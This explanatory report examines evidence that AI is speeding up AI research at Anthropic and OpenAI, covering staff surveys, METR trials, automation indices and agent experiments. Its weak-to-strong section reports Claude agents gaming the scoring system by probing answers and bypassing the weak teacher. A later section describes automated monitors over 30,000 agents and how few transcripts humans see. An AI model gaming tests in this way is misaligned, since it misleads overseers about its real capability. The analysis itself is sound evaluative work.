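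Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. The 20% result rules out a simple preference for whatever Claude proposes. A subtler bias could remain, because the judge was comparing a choice known to have led to a detour with a suggestion that nobody had tried and found faults in. The researchers were also working with Claude when they took these detours, and some may have followed its advice. If so, selecting for detours would count against the models that gave the advice, and could make their successors look better by comparison.

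Anthropic uses the researchers' choices as a yardstick for progress from one model to the next, which is fair, and says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison between people and models. With 129 moments, chance alone could shift the 64% by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published a larger test, in which Claude agents worked on a research problem for days. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a capable model when the only teacher available is a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open-weight models, which anyone can download, as teacher and student. They scored each method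 by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat data, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

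The agents had two advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also spent that time tuning older methods, while the agents could invent new ones, so the 23% does not show how well two researchers could have done with new methods of their own. Even so, $18,000 is a modest price for 800 hours of research, and Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded with several ideas the team had expected to fail.

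Besides the problem and the scoring, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, but recovered just under 69% of the gap, almost three times as much as the human baseline. Agents did worse with detailed instructions that imposed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when they could choose to try a small experiment first.

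The agents also exploited the scoring system. They could submit answers as often as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Some worked out the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified hacks that bypassed the task. But Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring let the agents optimise against the test data, so the 97% probably overestimates performance on new questions.

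Results on other tasks are more informative. The researchers applied the agents' best method from the chat data to mathematics and coding, adjusting only its settings. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but reduced performance in coding.

The experiment produced a large gain for a small student model, but when the researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective. The technical report describes it as one of the better ones, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat data, so the best method may not have been tried at full scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial poorly, and they tried only one simple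 way of getting judgements from the larger model.

### What outsiders can rerun

| Result | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries | Check them directly, because Google published the solutions |
| The 0.7%, 23% and 1% gains at Google | Try the method on other code, but not on Google's code or machines |
| Anthropic's training-code test | Build a similar test; Anthropic's essay does not include the code or the checks |
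| The next-step test | Build a similar test from other sessions, since the originals are Anthropic's internal work |
| Weak-to-strong supervision with small models | Repeat it, because the code, data and models are public |
| The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing without access to Anthropic's production system |

The mathematical discoveries are the easiest to verify. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method since 1969. Anyone can check the published procedure by working through it. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known solution in about 20% of more than 50 open problems, and matched it in about 75%. These results show that the loop can find things specialists had missed, which makes the claim about Gemini's kernel more believable but cannot confirm the 1% figure.

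Outsiders can also test the loop itself, because the method does not depend on anything that only Google has. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Why a fixed score favours the model

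An automatic score lets a model make many failed attempts without taking up a person's time. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing an improvement. A person who has time for 20 attempts has an 18% chance of finding one, while a model that makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to. But if a person had to spend ten minutes assessing each of the model's attempts, checking all 1,000 would take 167 hours, and most of the advantage would disappear.

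Wen and colleagues suggest that this kind of volume may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Their experiment supports this for problems with a reliable score. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most AI safety research is less tidy. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Much of the work on a frontier model also lacks a quick score. For example, developers may need an expensive training run to find out whether a new mix of training data will help a large model.

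A fixed score also leaves out the human work of deciding what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the agent to valid solutions. They often learned what to specify only after seeing what the agent did with an earlier version. Google reports that AlphaEvolve reduced months of kernel engineering to days, but those are days of automated experimentation and may not include the time its engineers spent preparing the task.

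## Staff estimates and the trials that test them

Automatic scores cover only work that a program can grade. Surveying researchers is the simplest way to find out how much AI helps with their whole job. Anthropic's staff have answered several such surveys since late 2025, and their estimates rose from about 2x to about 12x in less than a year.

### What Anthropic's staff have said

| Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
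|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Their own gain in productivity | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher | 15 put the chance below 50%; one gave no direct answer |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Median about 4 times |
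| A few months before October 2026 | Staff using Claude Mythos 5 | Productivity compared with no AI | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Staff using the best internal model | Productivity compared with no AI | About 12 times |

Anthropic published the first two surveys in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used the second again in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR reports that each survey had fewer than 20 respondents. In the Opus 4.5 survey, the mean was well above the median, so some respondents must have given much higher answers than the rest. In a group that small, two or three enthusiasts can raise the mean that much.

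The March poll was larger, and Anthropic worded its question more carefully. The company asked people from across the research teams to compare what they produced using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than the median of 4. It says many respondents may not have thought hard about biases or exactly what the question meant, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. The company gives no corrected figure, but still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could have without AI.

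The largest numbers come from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, which METR quoted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae says the same polls showed people working up to 12 times faster. It is therefore unclear whether the figure is an average or a maximum, and whether it measures productivity or speed. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

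A researcher who is literally 12 times as productive does a year's work in a month. The rise from 4 to 12 might reflect a real tripling even if staff exaggerated, as long as they exaggerated by the same factor in both polls. But different people probably answered the two polls. The March question also covered only projects that staff would have pursued anyway, and neither press account mentions such a limit.

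### How a sincere answer goes wrong

Everyone who answers such a question has to imagine how long their recent tasks would have taken without AI. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay had not written any code for about five months. A person in that position can only guess, because they have no recent experience of working without AI.

Estimating how long a human would have taken gets harder as the jobs get bigger. The engineer who oversaw Claude's 800 fixes to interface errors in April estimated that a human would have needed four years to make them. Nobody has done that job by hand, so there is no record to check the estimate against. Anthropic also lists the fixes among work that would not have happened otherwise. If the company would never have assigned an engineer to the problem for four years, Claude did not save it four years of labour.

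METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that might have taken 120 hours without it. If AI does nothing for the other 36 hours of work, repeating the week by hand would take 156 hours, so the academic could truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9 times, almost exactly the median in Anthropic's March poll. But without AI, the academic would not have built the website. If the site is worth as much as six hours of ordinary work, the week produced 42 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a gain of 5%.

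"How much faster are you?" can refer to the tasks a person would have done without AI or the tasks they do now. The second set includes more tasks that AI has made quick, so it gives a larger multiple. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents tend to answer for the second set. The wording of the March question should have reduced this ambiguity, but only partly. A researcher on a project that would have gone ahead anyway may now produce 50 charts for it instead of five, and each respondent has to decide whether the other 45 count as "output".

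People who find AI useful have more reason to answer a poll about it than people who tried it and stopped using it. Anthropic's essay reports 130 respondents but not how many people saw the poll. The respondents also work for the company that sells the model, and some of them helped make it.

### The February survey

In one case, staff were under pressure to give a low answer rather than a high one. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could not rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its harness and tools, the model could become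 a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months.

METR examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Its most damaging objection is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covers too wide a range. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was one in a thousand, and a safety argument depends on the difference.

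METR also doubted that staff could give calibrated answers, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. It was especially sceptical that staff could judge the best performance achievable with a model they had barely used.

Five of the 16 did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The number choosing the lowest answer then rose from 11 to 15. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic did not follow up with the other 11, who could have misread the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could have skewed the result even if every correction was honest.

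The sixteenth participant never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed it did. METR objected in its original review that this counted a missing response as a negative one. It dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR also criticized the survey's small sample and its framing, though it rated both criticisms as minor. It objected to the framing because Anthropic told staff in the survey's title and opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that brings stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

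METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on other grounds. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and the model had been public for months with no credible report that it had automated a field of research. For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, a record of how long each had used the model, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish without redactions. By November, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

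### The 2025 trial

METR distrusts self-reports because of an experiment it ran. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large public projects they maintained. The developers listed 246 tasks that they already planned to do. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI, and they recorded how long the task took. Easy tasks were therefore equally likely to fall in either group, so any consistent difference in time could be attributed to the tools. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

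The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%.

This result is now historical, since it reflects the models of February to June 2025. The participants had only moderate experience with AI and worked on mature projects they knew thoroughly, where a newcomer's help is least useful. The confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% slower. The more lasting finding is that 16 professionals who had just finished the tasks were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

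The developers in the trial believed that tasks took 80% of the unaided time, but they took 119%. Using this error to correct later surveys gives results that depend on how one applies it. A person who claims a fourfold gain is saying that AI cuts an hour of work to 15 minutes, or 25% of the unaided time.

| Claimed uplift | Corrected by adding 39 percentage points to the time | Corrected by multiplying the time by 1.49 |
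|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 times | 2.1 times | 8.1 times |

The trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported multiples, but it does not show what the correct multiple is or give any reason to prefer one column over the other. People who have since used coding agents every day for a year may judge them more accurately, or less.

### The follow-up, and the people who would not work without AI

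METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. METR (2026) reported in February that this time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. Both include zero, so the raw results alone don't rule out that AI had no effect.

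METR does not believe the raw numbers. By late 2025 many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, so they gave up less money by refusing. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

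Keeping tasks out of a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take five hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, almost by half, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%. METR thinks that holding back affected only a minority of people and tasks, so the real distortion was probably smaller than in this example, but the missing tasks are the ones AI helps with most.

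Those who took part caused other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, and so could no longer say how long a task had taken. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

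*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected a substantial benefit before they knew whether they could use AI. Their forecasts were still some guide to where AI would help, though they may have been poor at predicting how much. The developer with the highest estimated gain worked 25% faster. This is far below the multiples reported at Anthropic, but the developers most like Anthropic's staff presumably chose not to take part.

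A researcher at METR tried to avoid the problem of refusals by studying work that people had already done. Using transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026, the researcher estimated that seven of METR's technical staff had saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used Claude Code (METR, 2026). Staff who ran more agents at once may have saved more. The researcher calls these factors a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. Anthropic's 12-fold average for October is near the top of this range.

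### Asking about value instead of speed

A better survey question might produce more accurate estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked how much faster AI made them and, in three ways, how much more valuable it made their work. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

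The medians were 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, a smaller gap than METR had expected. METR had also designed two of the value questions to produce about the same answer, but the answers differed. People evidently find it hard to put a number on the value of their work, however the question is worded.

The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2026 figure is in line with what Anthropic's staff had said in the Opus 4.6 survey. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, though it could also have made them too cautious.

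METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose published work it could inspect, had overstated the gain, and it suspected the same of two others. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. This is a small sample, but it is the closest available check on answers as high as Anthropic's 12.

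The sample has obvious faults. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, many other participants came from its staff's networks, and METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average. It removed just 10 of 359 responses for inconsistency, but consistent responses can still be inaccurate.

The ratio between speed and value still gives a rough way to interpret Anthropic's March poll, which covers the same period. If staff there were estimating speed, as in METR's speed question, when they answered "4 times", and if the same discount applies to them, the gain in value would be between 1.9 and 2.7 times. Kwa's estimate from the volume of code, more than twofold, is similar. Neither estimate is solid, and they may agree by chance, but both are more believable than the poll's figure of 4.

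### What a multiple from inside a laboratory can establish

A high self-reported multiple is good evidence that staff like the tools and have reorganised their work around them. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, and a laboratory's researchers would presumably give up more. If a company asked the same people the same carefully worded question every few months, the trend would also be informative, even if the level was wrong. METR hopes to do this with its own respondents, and could then compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report that month.

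A staff estimate of uplift cannot establish how fast research is going, because it omits limits that affect a group more than a person, such as the supply of processors. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a true 12-fold uplift with unchanged computing power would make research about 3.9 times as fast, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate. Surveying more people does not correct a mistake they all make. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic with access to all of its internal data, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

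The obvious way to test staff estimates is a randomised trial inside a laboratory. Sample size would not be the main obstacle, because a few dozen tasks might be enough to confirm or rule out a fourfold speed-up. A speed-up that large would cut the time for a task by 75%, far outside any interval that METR has reported.

Lost output is a bigger problem, and it is greatest where the result would matter most. If AI makes researchers 1.2 times as productive, a trial that takes it away for half their working time reduces their output by 8%. If AI makes them four times as productive, the same trial reduces their output by 37.5%. A company racing to finish a model is unlikely to accept that loss to confirm something its managers already believe, and staff who have not written code for months may well refuse, as METR's volunteers did.

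It would also be hard to create a group that works entirely without AI. A researcher barred from using Claude would still run code that colleagues' agents had written, and an automated reviewer would still check the changes. If the company randomised whole teams to avoid this, it would have only a handful to compare, all working on different problems. The result that matters is whether a team found something that improved the next model, but that result may take months to appear and may depend on one good idea.

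Smaller experiments might avoid some of these problems. METR has suggested short, intensive trials at higher pay, and fixed tasks that every participant attempts with or without AI. For surveys inside AI companies, it recommends questioning managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more detached view than the researchers. It also proposes asking people what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then actually taking it away from some of them, so that they have a reason not to exaggerate.

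## The developers' own measures of who does the research

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures for how much of their research AI was doing. Both based these mainly on records of the work, which avoids asking staff to imagine a month without AI. But someone still has to decide what counts as a piece of research and how much of it the AI did.

### How Anthropic's index works

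Anthropic calls its measure the R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. Claude does the measuring, in three steps:

1. Claude agents search Slack messages and other internal documents for research and development activities. They found about 15,000.
2. Other agents investigate how staff and Claude carried out each activity.
3. A further set of agents rates each activity on a six-level scale, which Epoch AI developed.

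| Level | Division of work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI takes no part | Under about 10%, together with AL1 and AL2 |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI helps, but less than at AL3 | See AL0 |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI can do large portions of the task under close human direction | About 64% or slightly more |
| AL4, "leads" | AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
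| AL5, fully autonomous | AI does the whole task with no human in the loop | None |

Anthropic's other headline figure, more than 90%, combines AL3 and AL4, which press accounts did not always make clear. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude led 26% of the work and "also" collaborated on about 90%, which makes the two figures sound separate.

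If an evaluation runs too slowly, an engineer at AL3 might tell Claude which file to change, read the draft and decide what to try next. At AL4 the engineer asks for a faster evaluation and checks the result. At AL5 Claude would notice the problem, fix it and deploy the new version on its own.

The share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The chart in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) begins in August 2025, so nearly all of the increase came in the second half of the year it covers. But the underlying change may have been modest. If many activities were just short of the AL4 threshold in February, a slightly better model would have moved them all past it.

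### How the share depends on the unit

Imagine a researcher who spends a 40-hour week testing a new mix of training data. The work might divide into eight activities.

| Activity | Researcher's hours | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 4 | AL0 |
| Design the experiment | 8 | AL3 |
| Write the filtering code | 2 | AL4 |
| Launch the training runs | 1 | AL4 |
| Watch the runs | 1 | AL4 |
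| Make charts | 1 | AL4 |
| Interpret the results | 15 | AL3 |
| Write the report | 8 | AL3 |

Claude leads four of the eight activities, or 50%. If the agents that search the records count launching, watching and charting as one activity, "run the experiment", Claude leads two of six, or 33%. Weighted by the researcher's time, its share is 5 of 40 hours, or 12.5%. If the agents find only one activity, "test a new data mix", they would probably rate it AL3, and Claude's share would be 0%.

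Each of these measures is valid for a different question. Hours show where people's time goes, while a count of activities shows how many kinds of work staff can delegate. Neither gives much weight to choosing the research question, which may matter more than all the rest of the week's work.

Written records also capture some kinds of work more fully than others. An agent that runs an experiment leaves commands, logs and a summary, but two researchers who abandon a bad idea in conversation may leave no record. As more of the work passes through agents, the index covers more of it.

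Extra work can inflate this share, as it can the share of code. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog, writing before Anthropic published the index, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless for this reason. Suppose a team continues its 74 usual activities and has Claude lead 26 new ones that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share rises from zero to 26%, although it has taken over none of the team's existing work. The index is therefore better evidence that staff can delegate whole tasks than that Claude has taken over a quarter of their work.

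Even if Claude had taken over a quarter of the old work, the same index reading could fit different gains in speed. If the percentages referred to hours of the work people did before AI, removing 26% of those hours and leaving the rest unchanged would make the staff 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the 64% done in collaboration also took half as long, the staff would be about 2.4 times as fast (1/(0.10 + 0.32)).

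### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The most obvious danger is that the AI raters give Claude too much credit. They mostly see written accounts, and an agent's own summary of a task may leave out the time an engineer spent correcting the agent's work.

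The low figure for February is some evidence that the raters did not often mistake collaboration for leadership. If they had, the share that month should have been well above 1%. A constant bias of that kind also cannot explain a rise to 26%.

However, the bias may have grown. Agents that work longer write more about what they did, and newer models may describe it more persuasively. If the raters wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the August activities it did not lead, and correctly identified all those it did, the true share would be about 18%, which would still be a large increase since February.

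People could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of 200 of the 15,000 activities without seeing Claude's answers, and asking the staff involved where the records were unclear. This would estimate the share to within about six percentage points. Neither Business Today nor Mint reports a human check of this kind. The most useful result to publish would be how often people and Claude disagree about whether an activity is AL3 or AL4, since the headline figure depends on that boundary.

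### What supervision means with 30,000 agents

The difference between AL4 and AL5 is a human supervisor, and Anthropic's other figures suggest that supervision is often light. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so there were nearly six agents per employee, even counting employees who do no research.

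Software does most of the monitoring. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, Mint reports. That comes to over 21,000 blocked decisions out of more than a billion. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this review.

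These systems look for dangerous behaviour. The engineer who assigned a task may also check the result, but an engineer running several agents at once can follow only part of what each one does. An activity counts as supervised whether the engineer reads every change or approves the work after glancing at the summary. The share at AL5 could stay at zero for a long time while the human contribution to AL4 work shrinks to very little.

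Anthropic's figures on safety work put a rough upper limit on AI's share of the research, measured by computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the part that AI drove. AI therefore drove at most about half of the research by this measure. If it had driven more, AI-driven safety work alone would have exceeded the 6% used by all safety work. Anthropic calls the safety figures conservative estimates, so this limit is loose.

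### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chief executive Sam Altman had set the September deadline for this goal in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

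OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements". It gives several indicators but no pass mark, such as a required success rate on two-day tasks.

| Indicator | What OpenAI reports | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | Less than total human working time before June; 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August | An hour of running time is not an hour of human work |
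| Median researcher's use of agents | Modest in January; more than $600 a day at customer prices by mid-August | More expensive models would also raise it |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August 2026 since the count began in January 2025 | Computing power also grew |
| Requests for technical help | Fewer posts in a main support channel | Shows relief for support teams, not new findings |
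| Success on tasks given to agents | Generally higher from January to July | Researchers choose which tasks to hand over |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents that each run for two hours make up one, even if they fail or duplicate each other's work. eWeek rightly treats the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Use is also very uneven. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day, over ten times the median.

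The number of experiments reached its record in a month when OpenAI had restricted work on its most capable model. The company had tightened controls on its researchers after the attack on Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it confined the Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers can evidently keep running experiments when they can't run the ones they most want to, so the record doesn't show that research was progressing faster than ever.

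Attendance at OpenAI's office hours is a more convincing sign that agents really help, because nobody was treating it as a target. Researchers used to ask other teams why their experiments had failed, and some teams held office hours to answer them. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by humans. The most likely explanation is that agents now answer many of them.

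OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy that Epoch AI designed for AI research. The taxonomy has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of the agents grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

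That last result fits the intern label, but OpenAI measured it in tokens, which understates the importance of planning. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens of code and 20 tokens recommending that the team drop an experiment, the recommendation is about 0.1% of the output, even if it determines the team's work for the next month.

### How often the agents needed help

OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. The company estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and counted only tasks whose outcome the judge could determine. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several task lengths. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

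This limits how many tasks the agents could have completed alone. If they had succeeded at every four-to-eight-hour task, they would have completed fewer than half without intervention. If they succeeded at 60%, they completed fewer than 30% without intervention. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, such as a hint from a researcher who happened to be watching.

These interventions don't refute OpenAI's claim, because the definition of a research intern allows for human direction. A human intern would also need help during most half-day tasks. But the definition also covers tasks that take a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the word "automated".

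The writer Ramez Naam drew a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's charts in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads them as showing that the length of task agents could complete without help 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. If so, more people were using the agents, and for more work, but the agents had not become much more reliable on their own.

Naam's reading is compatible with OpenAI's report of rising success rates, because a measure set at 80% reliability can miss improvement below that level. If unaided success on one-hour tasks rose from 40% to 70%, for example, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time might not change, but researchers would have to step in on 30 tasks in every hundred instead of 60.

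The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, and they may also give agents harder problems of the same length. If so, the models would have improved somewhat even where the line is flat. But leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because models tend to do best where success is easy to check. Naam's point is strongest as a description of the researchers' working day, since as late as July they could not hand over an hour's work and safely assume that it would come back correct.

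### Comparing the two companies

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's "over half" cannot be compared, because the two companies could be working in exactly the same way and still report different figures. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why an evaluation gives odd results and correct one mistaken assumption partway through, after which the agent finishes a job that would have taken a person six hours. OpenAI would record a success with an intervention. Anthropic's raters might put the task at AL4, because Claude did most of it from a high-level prompt, or at AL3, if the correction looked like close direction.

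The percentages are also shares of different totals. OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic's index also includes activities in which AI played no part. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

A common measure is feasible because both companies already use Epoch AI's work. OpenAI adopted Epoch's list of research phases, and Anthropic adopted its levels of automation. If both published the share of work at each level within each phase, weighted by human hours, outsiders could see whether AI leads, for example, 80% of the building but 2% of the deciding, or whether its share is more even across phases. The companies would still need common rules for dividing work into activities, and human raters to check samples at both.

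Both companies say they want more disclosure. OpenAI thinks the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wants to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'*, and plans to publish its measurements regularly. But each company chose its own measures, and a high figure can both warn governments and advertise the company to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the index, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* noted.

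### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November OpenAI proposed measuring how well models predict text, which does not depend on who did the research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure in a post that The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should compare their models on this measure and agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

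Log-perplexity is the loss that pretraining reduces, averaged over the tokens of text that the developer kept out of the training data. A model that predicted every correct token with certainty would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37% (e^−0.99).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
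|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but expected to be "transformative" |

Pachocki prefers this measure to benchmarks because the same prediction test works for models built years apart, whereas the tests that suited GPT-2 were largely useless by GPT-4. It also applies equally to models designed by people and by AI. A developer could gain little from automating most of its research, or a great deal from automating one crucial part. The prediction score would reflect that difference, but an automation index might not.

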